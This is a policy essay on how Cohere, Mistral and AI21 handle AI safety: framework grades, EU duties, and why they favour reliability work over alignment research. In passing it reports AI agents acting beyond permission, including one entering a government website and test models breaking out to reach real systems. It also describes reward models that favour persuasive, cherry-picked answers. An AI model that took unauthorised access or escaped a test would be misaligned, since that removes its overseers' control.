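*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit research organisation SaferAI, grades the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

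The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and traces how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and the measurements that would show it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers the protections, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
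|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere has the lowest overall score, a little below what a company would get for barely acknowledging every criterion. It does best on treatment, where it ranks ninth, ahead of Naver, Magic and xAI. Its security controls and filters probably account for much of that result.

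Cohere's lowest score, 5%, is for analysis. SaferAI looks for a stated maximum risk, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, and for pairs of measurements that work as an if-then rule. For example, if a model can help a novice carry out a certain attack, the company must not release it until its filters block a certain share of such requests. Cohere's framework has neither. It also doesn't commit the company to stop work if the protections fall short, or trace how a model's answer could lead to mass harm. On governance, Cohere names who makes the final decision but no risk officer, internal auditor or board committee to challenge it.

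Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company can score well without following its own text, and a careful company that writes little gets a low score. They also checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

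The ranking also makes the companies missing from it look better than they should. Cohere came last of the twelve companies ranked, but the other eight signatories had no framework to grade.

### How much of the score survives Cohere's reply

Cohere can reply that most of these criteria presuppose catastrophic risks that its models do not pose. A company whose models answer workplace questions, such as those about parental leave, has little reason to plan for a model that copies itself to other computers. On this view, Cohere scored 8% mainly because it declined to write about risks that don't apply to it. Even Anthropic scored only 34%, and Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as aspirational.

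This is a good answer for some of the missing points. SaferAI's treatment criteria include evidence that a model would not act against its developers, and a company well behind the leaders can reasonably leave that work until later. One part of the grading also looks harsh. Cohere explicitly rejects several risks and gives its reasons, while most companies leave risks out without explanation. Yet Cohere scored no more than 10% for justifying what it excluded, as did every other graded company except Anthropic, OpenAI and G42. Still, Cohere's reasons concern the state of research in general. A test showing that its Command models give a would-be attacker no useful help would have been a better justification.

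The reply does nothing for the governance score. A risk officer or an internal audit is as useful against discriminatory hiring as against biological weapons. Banks, which are among Cohere's main customers, normally have someone outside the team that built a risk model check it before they rely on it. At Cohere, the team that builds the models runs the final tests and a scientific executive decides. If Cohere matched Anthropic's 49% for governance and changed nothing else, its overall score would be

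(7 + 5 + 12 + 49) / 4 ≈ 18%

which is the median. With the best existing practice on every governance criterion, it would score about 25% and come third. Cohere could therefore go from last place to the top quarter of the table without changing its mind about catastrophic risk.

The reply also doesn't account for the missing thresholds. Cohere had already agreed to this requirement in Seoul, so SaferAI did not invent it. A threshold specifies what evidence would change the company's mind, and setting one doesn't presuppose that a model is dangerous today. Without one, "our models do not pose this risk" might be true of the current model, but readers can't tell how Cohere would notice if it stopped being true.

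The evidence on cyberattacks has already changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Cohere's models may be well behind Mythos, but the risk is now "known, measurable, or observable", Cohere's own test for the risks it should deal with. Cohere also acquired some of this ability when it bought AISLE. By Cohere's own principles, its February 2025 framework needs revision.

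The case on biological weapons is less clear. Cohere asked for studies that compare people using a language model with people using only the internet. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had run a trial measuring how much its current flagship model helps people. That supports Cohere's complaint that the evidence is thin, but not the conclusion that the risk is low, because nobody has studied these models closely enough to know.

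Cohere could set a useful threshold while keeping its focus on risks supported by evidence. Before each release, it could run public tests of cyber and biological ability and promise a full assessment if a model passed a score set in advance. A score far below that threshold would give Cohere the evidence it now lacks for its present view. Such tests would not catch every danger, and neither Cohere nor any other company in SaferAI's study had a proper process for finding risks outside the familiar categories.

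A more cynical defence is that the larger companies' promises have not lasted. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had graded with a new version. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Cohere never made such a pledge in its framework, so it has none to withdraw. But outsiders could see the other companies retreat only because those companies had published specific commitments, so a change in Cohere's attitude to severe risks would be much harder to detect.

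### Mistral and the EU Code of Practice

Mistral promised to publish a framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists it as unpublished, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, and there still appears to be none as of early December. Mistral could argue that Large 4 falls outside the definition of frontier AI because it trails the best closed models. Its own announcement would weaken that argument, since Mistral wrote there that Large 4 "pushes the frontier" of open-weight performance.

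The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F and ranked it last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. Mistral failed five of the six categories and got a D- for sharing information. The reviewers criticised its leaders for consistently downplaying severe risks, and its models for poor results on safety tests. The institute did not grade Cohere or AI21.

This index measures more than safety practice. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered its questionnaire and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral did neither, but a careful company could make the same choices. The grade also predates Large 4, since the index assessed Mistral Large 3. These limits don't excuse Mistral for lacking the framework it had publicly promised.

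European law may matter more than the Seoul promise. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the potential for very large-scale harm. The law presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

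Mistral hasn't given a total for Large 4, but it did disclose that it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Suppose that each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for hardware of this generation. Reaching the threshold would then take

10²⁵ / (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million seconds

or about 30 days. A common rule of thumb gives another estimate:

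training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. Developers of large models now often use tens of trillions, so Large 4 is very probably above the threshold, though only Mistral can confirm it.

For a model in this class, the Code requires much of what SaferAI looks for. The company must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must work out how each risk could lead to harm and run open-ended tests for unexpected abilities. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

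A company following the Code could not set loss of control aside as speculative, as Cohere does. The Code would apply to Cohere if the company signed it, trained a model above the threshold and offered that model in Europe. Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha makes the last condition more relevant.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce them on August 2, 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering a recall. Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 two months after that date.

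Mistral seems to have published neither a safety framework nor a model report for Large 4. It may still have complied with the Code, because these documents go to the AI Office and outsiders would not necessarily see them. If it has, its F for safety frameworks partly reflects secrecy. But the Seoul commitment was to publish, and a bank or hospital can't use an unpublished report to choose a model.

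Mistral reports a refusal rate for Large 4 on only one of the Code's four risks, cyberattack. Customers have no comparable figure for the other three.

Open release makes this gap more serious. Under the Code, a company must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes them. For Large 4, that duty ended with the release in October, and only an assessment made before then could have led the company to withhold the model.

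Mistral's usage policy may help to explain the missing framework. The first principle it lists is neutrality, because "technology should be as neutral as possible". The company also wants to minimise abuse while trusting users to choose their own controls. That view is hard to reconcile with a threshold for intolerable risk, which commits the developer to deciding that models with certain abilities are too dangerous for anyone to download. Mistral nevertheless promised in Seoul to make that decision if necessary.

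Mistral also discloses little in other areas. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores it zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes the company's statement that it does not communicate about its datasets. When it released Large 4, Mistral advertised the model's "clear lineage from inception to release". Customers mostly have to trust that claim, though regulators may be able to check it.

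### AI21 Labs

AI21 isn't among the 20 signatories, and neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute graded it. It does not appear to have published a safety framework. This is easier to defend than Mistral's silence, because AI21 broke no promise and stopped selling language models in 2026.

AI21's agent software, Maestro, raises a different problem, because its search for the best combination of models and tools could work as well for a harmful task as for a useful one. Stelling and colleagues list better software around a model among the changes that can require new protections even when the model stays the same. A developer might test its model alone, find it harmless and release it, and a customer could then use software like Maestro to make it considerably more capable. AI21 could address this with a short document stating which tasks Maestro will not optimise and how the company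 would detect attempts.

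## Why these companies put reliability first

Larger labs sell grounded answers too. Anthropic offers a citation feature for its Claude models, and OpenAI researchers helped write a thorough account of why models hallucinate. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have teams that study whether models deceive their overseers or resist correction. Cohere, AI21 and Mistral appear to have published very little alignment research of this kind. This apparent gap needs explaining more than their work on grounding does.

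### The shared principles of 2022

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 jointly advised providers of language models in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), published before Mistral existed. They recommended that providers ban uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and enforce the ban with content filters, usage limits, approval of customers' applications and monitoring for unusual activity. They also recommended testing for bias and unsafe behaviour, publishing known weaknesses and treating the people who review model output with respect.

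Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the statement, and VentureBeat saw their support as a possible consensus among commercial developers. But the statement does not mention the issues in either of the agendas that later divided them: invented answers, citations and private data in one, and weapons and loss of control in the other.

The split was visible within a year. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI21 launched Contextual Answers that July. In October, Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) listed bias, reliability, toxicity, privacy and security among the significant risks of AI. It gave Cohere's assistant, Coral, as an example of a technical remedy because Coral's answers cited documents that users could check.

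Cohere also moved away from one of its 2022 recommendations, that providers monitor for unusual activity. Sacra estimates that most of Cohere's revenue now comes from private deployments, where the company receives no text to monitor.

Five explanations for the companies' priorities make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Customer demand | Companies fix the faults that buyers notice, and change course when buyers' worries change |
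| Limited money and staff | Safety research grows with funding, and the smallest company does the least |
| Legal liability | Companies deal first with harms that could get them or their customers sued |
| Leaders' beliefs | Companies neglect risks that their leaders think unlikely, and act when the leaders change their minds |
| Division of labour | Small companies use the larger labs' research and let those labs lead on extreme risks |

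### What customers pay for

Cohere sells to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, which worry about leaks and about losing access to a supplier. Gomez has emphasised the second worry. In June 2026, the month when a US order cut customers off from two Anthropic models, he warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) described the choice as one between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom".

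If demand explains these companies' priorities, those priorities should also change with buyers' worries, and in the autumn of 2026 they seem to have done so. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber et al., 2026) reports that the founders interviewed saw the new alarm about AI as mainly a cybersecurity problem. Erik Bernhardsson of the infrastructure company Modal said that an attacker could now exploit a vulnerable system within hours. He was using AI models to replace some expensive security consultants. By mid-November Cohere had bought the security company AISLE, and Mistral had released Large 4 and was marketing it largely on cybersecurity. Researchers on catastrophic risk had worried about AI-assisted attacks for years, but the two companies invested heavily in the problem once businesses would pay for protection.

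One problem with this explanation is that the larger labs also sell to businesses. Dotan and colleagues put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion and Anthropic's, reportedly, above $65 billion, with coding tools as the great success. Anthropic has studied alignment while serving corporate customers. Business demand therefore explains the products Cohere and Mistral built much better than it explains why they left out alignment research.

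Cohere could have funded some alignment research, since it pays for other research that few customers would ask for. It told the Senate in 2023 that its non-profit lab had supported more than 25 papers in a year and built a community of over 1,500 researchers in 107 countries. One large project improved models' performance in many languages. The lab was also interested in interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, which many alignment researchers rely on.

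### Money, staff and published research

The gap in resources is still enormous. If Anthropic spent 1% of its revenue on alignment, it would spend $650 million, more than three times Cohere's revenue of about $200 million. The same share of Cohere's revenue would be about $2 million, enough for perhaps five or six researchers and a little computing power.

Five or six good researchers can produce useful alignment work, as small non-profits do. Anthropic did alignment research before it had a product to sell, but it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by mid-2022. AI21 had raised $118 million after its Series B round, according to CTech, and has 70 employees left after this year's layoffs, so it cannot reasonably be expected to start an alignment team now. In 2023, though, it had researchers good enough to write two careful papers on retrieval and factuality, so money alone does not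 explain its choice of subject then.

Publications give a rough measure of what a company's researchers work on. Cohere's *Research Papers* lists work by its lab and technical staff. Judging by title and subject tag, one of the six papers dated from September 12 to October 26, 2026 is about safety, specifically refusing harmful requests in African languages. The other five are about cultural riddles, speech, translation, teams of coding agents and the automation of tasks by agents. None of the titles mentions alignment.

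Six papers are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a random sample, one in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. Papers on other subjects can also contain safety work that their titles don't mention. The list is more useful as evidence of skill, because a company whose researchers can make teams of coding agents more capable probably has people who could study how to keep such teams under control.

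None of the three companies appears to publish the number of people who work on safety, though Cohere has named the people who approve releases and lead its security work. Job advertisements are a poor substitute because they show vacancies rather than existing staff.

The funding explanation will be easier to test now that Cohere and Mistral have raised billions in 2026. If a shortage of funds explains the missing research, that research should start to appear, but early signs are not encouraging. Cohere's promises to the Canadian government include figures for jobs and computing but none for safety research. Mensch has said that Mistral is raising capital for the computing it needs to train larger models. It will still be a year or more before anyone can judge this fairly, since Cohere announced the first close of its round only at the end of October.

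Some safety measures cost almost nothing, so a shortage of money can't explain their absence. In its December 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM gave Mistral zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data and computing. Several require only a single number, such as the quantity of training data rounded to one significant figure or the number of chips used. Mistral's engineers presumably had these figures. Mistral later disclosed the number of chips used for Large 4, so it can publish such details when it wants to.

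Mistral says it doesn't disclose its training data because it considers the datasets proprietary. When companies withhold this information, they also make it harder for copyright owners to sue.

### Legal liability

Courts can deal with an ordinary wrong answer fairly easily. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for about C$800 because its website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The case had an identifiable victim, a false statement and a company to pay. The chatbot had even linked to the page with the correct rule, but the tribunal did not think the passenger should have had to check one part of the website against another. A business that reads this case will want its chatbot to give accurate answers as well as links.

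Catastrophic harm is a much worse fit for the courts. Suppose that criminals use a downloaded model to attack a hospital network. The victims would have to find out which model the criminals used and show that it made a difference. Liability also loses its force once the damage exceeds the value of the company:

loss to the owners = the smaller of the damage and the company's value

Bloomberg valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion in October. An accident that caused $200 billion of damage would therefore cost Cohere's owners no more than one that caused $21 billion, so the law would give them no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. The owners of every AI company have a similar limit on their losses, although the limit is higher for a more valuable company.

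If fear of the law set priorities, however, Mistral's models should have been hardest to misuse where the legal risk was greatest. Child sexual exploitation is surely among the greatest legal risks, yet Enkrypt AI's figures imply that roughly half of its child-safety prompts drew harmful responses from the Pixtral models.

The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed, also impose legal duties concerning catastrophic risk. If liability explains these companies' priorities, Mistral should come to do more work on such risks than Cohere, which has not faced the same pressure. Mistral's confidential reports to the AI Office may describe some of this work, but its public statements show no such shift.

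### What the leaders believe

Gomez has doubted the danger of human extinction from AI for years. In June 2023 he called spending all our time on that debate "an absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). He considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable and worried more about large numbers of fake accounts making an opinion look popular, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight. In October 2023, Cohere told the Senate that stoking existential fear was a distraction, and arguably a convenient one for incumbents.

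At the Collision conference in Toronto, Gomez said he expected it would "take us a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly", according to The Canadian Press' *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*. Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's non-profit lab, refused to sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI for a different reason. She objected that it was short enough to recite in full during a panel discussion, according to The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*. Her complaint was about the quality of the debate, and someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously could share it.

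The disagreement with the larger labs became much sharper in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

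Gomez replied the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused the largest companies of trying to bend competition rules so they could set everyone's standards and pace, which he called a cartel. That week he also said that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be in charge of AI safety (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*) and challenged doomsday predictions at a Canadian conference (Kervin, 2026, *AI companies need to show their work*).

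The essay's best historical example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as official raters and published no criteria for newcomers. Companies that issued securities paid these firms for ratings, and the firms later gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed. The example is a good warning against letting incumbents write safety rules, but the conflict of interest Gomez describes also exists at Cohere, where the team that builds a model runs its final safety tests.

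Gomez also warned that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. If its leaders' beliefs governed Cohere's safety policy, the company should then have revised its 2025 framework, which treats malware requests as unlikely. Instead, it bought AISLE, which gives it a security business. The purchase is at least as consistent with customer demand as with a change of mind.

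Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst explained his view of what safety should mean in June 2026, at a school for AI safety students run by the Canadian research institute CIFAR, with Cohere as a sponsor. He regards scenarios of machines escaping their servers as unrealistic, according to *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026). He wants models to follow the preamble, the standing instructions from the company that deploys them, "And that's it." For example, a business could forbid hacking, while a security agency could allow it.

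This is an incomplete theory of alignment. Nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its preamble reliably when a document contains hidden commands, or when the model works unsupervised for hours. Meeting Frosst's own standard would require much of the research that Cohere isn't publishing. The standard also offers no protection against a malicious preamble, and anyone who downloads Command A+ can write its preamble.

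Mensch's argument was at first about market power. In June 2026 he accused American competitors of "le marketing de la peur", or fear marketing. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to keep others from catching up. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports that Mistral repeated the charge three days after Amodei's appeal, saying some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position.

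On September 29 Mensch went further, telling CNBC that the US debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He had plenty of recent events to cite, which Constantin (2026) recounts in *A cover for the negligence*. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier in September an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models reached the internet in three cases during a test, and each time got into an organisation's real systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

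Mensch told CNBC that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with software to monitor their agents. Mensch is right that a lab can warn about superintelligence and still be careless about a test environment. But poor containment explains only how an agent got out, not why it went somewhere it had no permission to go, which is partly a question for alignment research. The cancelled release also weakens the charge of negligence, since a negligent company would probably have shipped the model.

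By contrast, the headline of the Globes interview with AI21's Shoham quotes him as saying that AI "isn't too smart, it's too dumb", and he named unreliability as his biggest concern. In CTech's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, he rejects both extreme hopes and extreme fears because of AI's limitations.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's models will run a company unaided, but it is weak evidence that they are safe. A few errors can ruin the kind of business Shoham has in mind, while an attacker can fail most of the time and still do damage. Anthropic's Mythos has since found and exploited flaws in major operating systems, which makes the argument that models are too incompetent to be dangerous much weaker for cyberattacks.

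These opinions all suit the people who hold them. Cohere and Mistral would suffer if the largest labs wrote the rules, while OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling protection against AI attacks, as Dotan and colleagues point out. Motives therefore don't help much in deciding who is right about the risks. Anthropic faces similar buyers and courts, but it pays people to study loss of control because its leaders take that risk seriously. Hiring may be part of the reason, since researchers who worry about extinction are more likely to join Anthropic than Cohere, and their colleagues' views probably reinforce their own.

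### Leaving alignment to the larger labs

It would be easy to defend a deliberate division of labour in which the largest labs studied extreme risks and smaller companies improved everyday products, since the largest labs have the most capable models and the most money.

Neither Cohere nor Mistral accepts a role in which others take charge of safety. Gomez discussed reliance on a handful of AI companies as possibly the industry's biggest risk (Newcomer Pod, *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*, 2026). In October Mensch warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026). Cohere was still writing about "AI cartels" on December 4.

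The same result can come about without any agreement. Published research is free for everyone, so a small developer can benefit from alignment work without paying for it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences partly as alignment research, and Cohere used a version of it for Command A. The incentive to let others pay is strongest for small companies. Suppose that a research project costs $20 million and would save these four developers an expected $100 million in total, by preventing an accident that drives customers away from all of them. If each developer's saving is proportional to its revenue, the shares are:

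| Company | Approximate annual revenue | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $62 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $38 million |
| Mistral | $0.4 billion | $0.4 million |
| Cohere | $0.2 billion | $0.2 million |

The cost and the saving are invented. The revenue estimates for the two smaller companies are Calcalist's from May, and those for the others date from September. Even so, Anthropic or OpenAI would gain by paying for the whole project alone, while Cohere would get back about a cent for each dollar it spent. The project is worth doing for the group, but a small company that looks only at its own returns will wait for a large one to do it.

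Waiting for the larger labs works only if they study the problems that the smaller companies create. Mistral's downloaded models and Cohere's private deployments have to stay safe without the vendor's help, and a lab that mostly hosts its own models has less reason to work out how to achieve that.

### Which explanation fits which company

AI21's focus on reliability is the easiest to explain. The company is short of money and has stopped selling language models, and Shoham thinks unreliability is the greater danger. At Cohere, the leaders' beliefs seem to matter most in explaining why it does no alignment research, since it has funded other research that customers didn't request. Customers have had more influence on what it built.

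Mistral's reasons are harder to explain. Mensch expects agents to behave unexpectedly, European law requires the company to take extreme risks seriously, and investors have given it billions. Dotan and colleagues write that Mistral can't shake its "identity crisis", and its safety policy has a similar problem, because the company criticises the American labs' warnings while trying to build models as powerful as theirs. Mensch told CNBC that their lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close it "very significantly". If he is right, Mistral will soon be unable to argue that extreme risks are a matter for companies with more capable models. How it tests that next model, and whether it publishes the results before releasing the weights, will be better evidence of why it puts reliability first than its statements so far.

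## Whether reliability work counts as safety work

A company's motives don't settle whether its work makes anyone safer. A car maker may fit better brakes only because they sell, and the brakes will still stop the car. A fairer way to judge grounding, citations and privacy is to ask four things about them:

- Does the work prevent real harm?
- Does it address severe harm?
- Does it still help as models become more capable?
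- Would the market have produced it anyway?

Whether buyers already demand reliability affects how much credit a developer deserves more than it affects safety. Brakes save lives even when every buyer demands them, but a manufacturer that fits them has done no more than its competitors.

### Harm from wrong answers

Hallucinations have already lost people money and damaged their reputations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them when the court raised doubts. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A tool that searches a database of real decisions and links to each one makes this mistake much harder to make, though the legal research tools of 2024 still hallucinated on a sixth to a third of test questions.

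The Air Canada ruling is the other famous example, but it is a less clear case. The passenger used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of software. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The chatbot may not have hallucinated in the modern sense, but the same law would apply to a language model that misled a customer.

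The case also shows how grounding differs from citation. The passenger would have saved the money if the chatbot's answer had matched the page it linked to, but the link alone did not prevent the loss. Grounding therefore prevents harm directly, while a citation does so only if someone reads the source.

Privacy also prevents harm. If a hospital runs a model on its own servers, an attacker who breaks into the vendor's network will find no patient records there.

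### When ordinary errors become severe

Most wrong answers do limited damage, but there can be many of them. Suppose ten million wrong answers a year cost people €50 each, or €500 million in total. A cyberattack that would cost €500 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has the same expected annual cost. By that measure, preventing ordinary errors deserves as much attention as preventing the attack. But many people would reasonably pay more to prevent the attack, because it could cause a long power cut in which people die, and those deaths can't be reversed the way a €50 loss can be refunded.

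The two kinds of harm also overlap more than they used to. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. If an engineer at a water company asks an assistant for the maximum dose of a chemical, a wrong answer could poison a town. Grounding the answer in an up-to-date copy of the right manual would protect against severe harm.

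A failure of accuracy can be serious even when a tool does not hallucinate. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a tool from the medical records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed reliable until hospitals used it and it missed two thirds of cases, a problem that citations would not have fixed.

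Grounding and privacy offer much less protection against people who want to cause harm. In tests, many models gave more harmful answers when they had documents to work from. Private deployment keeps a power company's network plans hidden from outsiders, but it also keeps the vendor from seeing a malicious customer.

### A broad idea of safety

Work that addresses only some severe harms can still be safety work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the best case for using the term broadly. It reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts the risks they cover into eight types. The most common is noise and outliers, meaning flawed or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. The least common is undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

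Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this research to safety engineering in aviation and medicine, where most of the work is preventing ordinary failures. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes researchers who care about other dangers and misleads the public. They say it also creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential risk. Some of Cohere's leaders have expressed such doubts.

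The proportions in the review depend heavily on its search method. The search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which brings in a large technical field concerned with noisy data. The review also left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, along with the online forums where researchers discuss much of the work on advanced AI. It is good evidence that reliability has long been part of safety research, but weak evidence of how large a part.

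Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that they do not mean to diminish concern about existential risk. A company can therefore cite them to count hallucination as a safety problem, but not to exclude other risks. An airline that maintains its engines well is doing safety work, but it would be redefining safety if it stopped screening passengers and announced that safety meant well-maintained engines. Cohere's framework comes close to such a redefinition when it counts harmful inaccuracy as a safety risk but sets aside biological weapons and autonomy as speculative.

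### Citations as a way to supervise models

The history of citations in model answers supports the companies' case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed cited answers partly so that people could supervise models whose claims were hard to check.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and save quotes, and it then wrote an answer from those quotes. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and could use the references to judge accuracy without doing their own research. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer.

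The idea came from people concerned with alignment. Nakano and colleagues thank Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for suggesting that they work on factual errors, and the alignment researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite. Its software could force every quotation to match the source word for word, which rules out invented quotations. On one set of factual questions, human raters found 80% of the answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. Menick and colleagues thank Arthur Mensch, later Mistral's chief executive, among others, for work on DeepMind's language-modelling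 software.

Supervision that checks claims against a source should become more valuable as models learn more. Someone who can't judge a claim about an obscure drug interaction may still be able to tell whether a given paragraph supports it. Grounding also stays useful because even a very capable model can't work out a particular company's leave policy from general ability alone.

But training a model to support its answers can also train it to persuade. WebGPT's reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and predicts that people will prefer A with probability

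P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, there is a 73% chance that people will prefer A. The score depends on what convinced people, which is not always what was true. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of its answers contained a misleading quotation that people would find more convincing than any honest one. At least one of the 64 answers would contain such a quotation about 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and the program would return it, compared with 1% of the time if it wrote only one answer.

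Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages models to cherry-pick references, and that more capable models will probably make the problem worse. They also worry that citations make an answer look authoritative, so people may trust it too much.

Menick and colleagues measured a related gap with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings", which is literally false, and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan as evidence.

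Both groups suggest debate as a partial remedy, in which one model defends a claim and another looks for evidence against it. Cohere's citation format has a field for sources that support a statement but none for sources that contradict it. A customer could add a second search for contrary evidence, which would catch some cherry-picking. Making that work against a model that argues better than its reader is an alignment research problem, so citations will probably remain useful for supervision only if someone does that research.

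### Why faithfulness does not show honesty

A citation can fully support a statement without showing that the model is honest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) repeats a distinction from earlier research between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match the model's "belief", meaning roughly what its internal workings represent as true. Faithfulness concerns only whether a statement matches the documents, so it guarantees neither truthfulness nor honesty.

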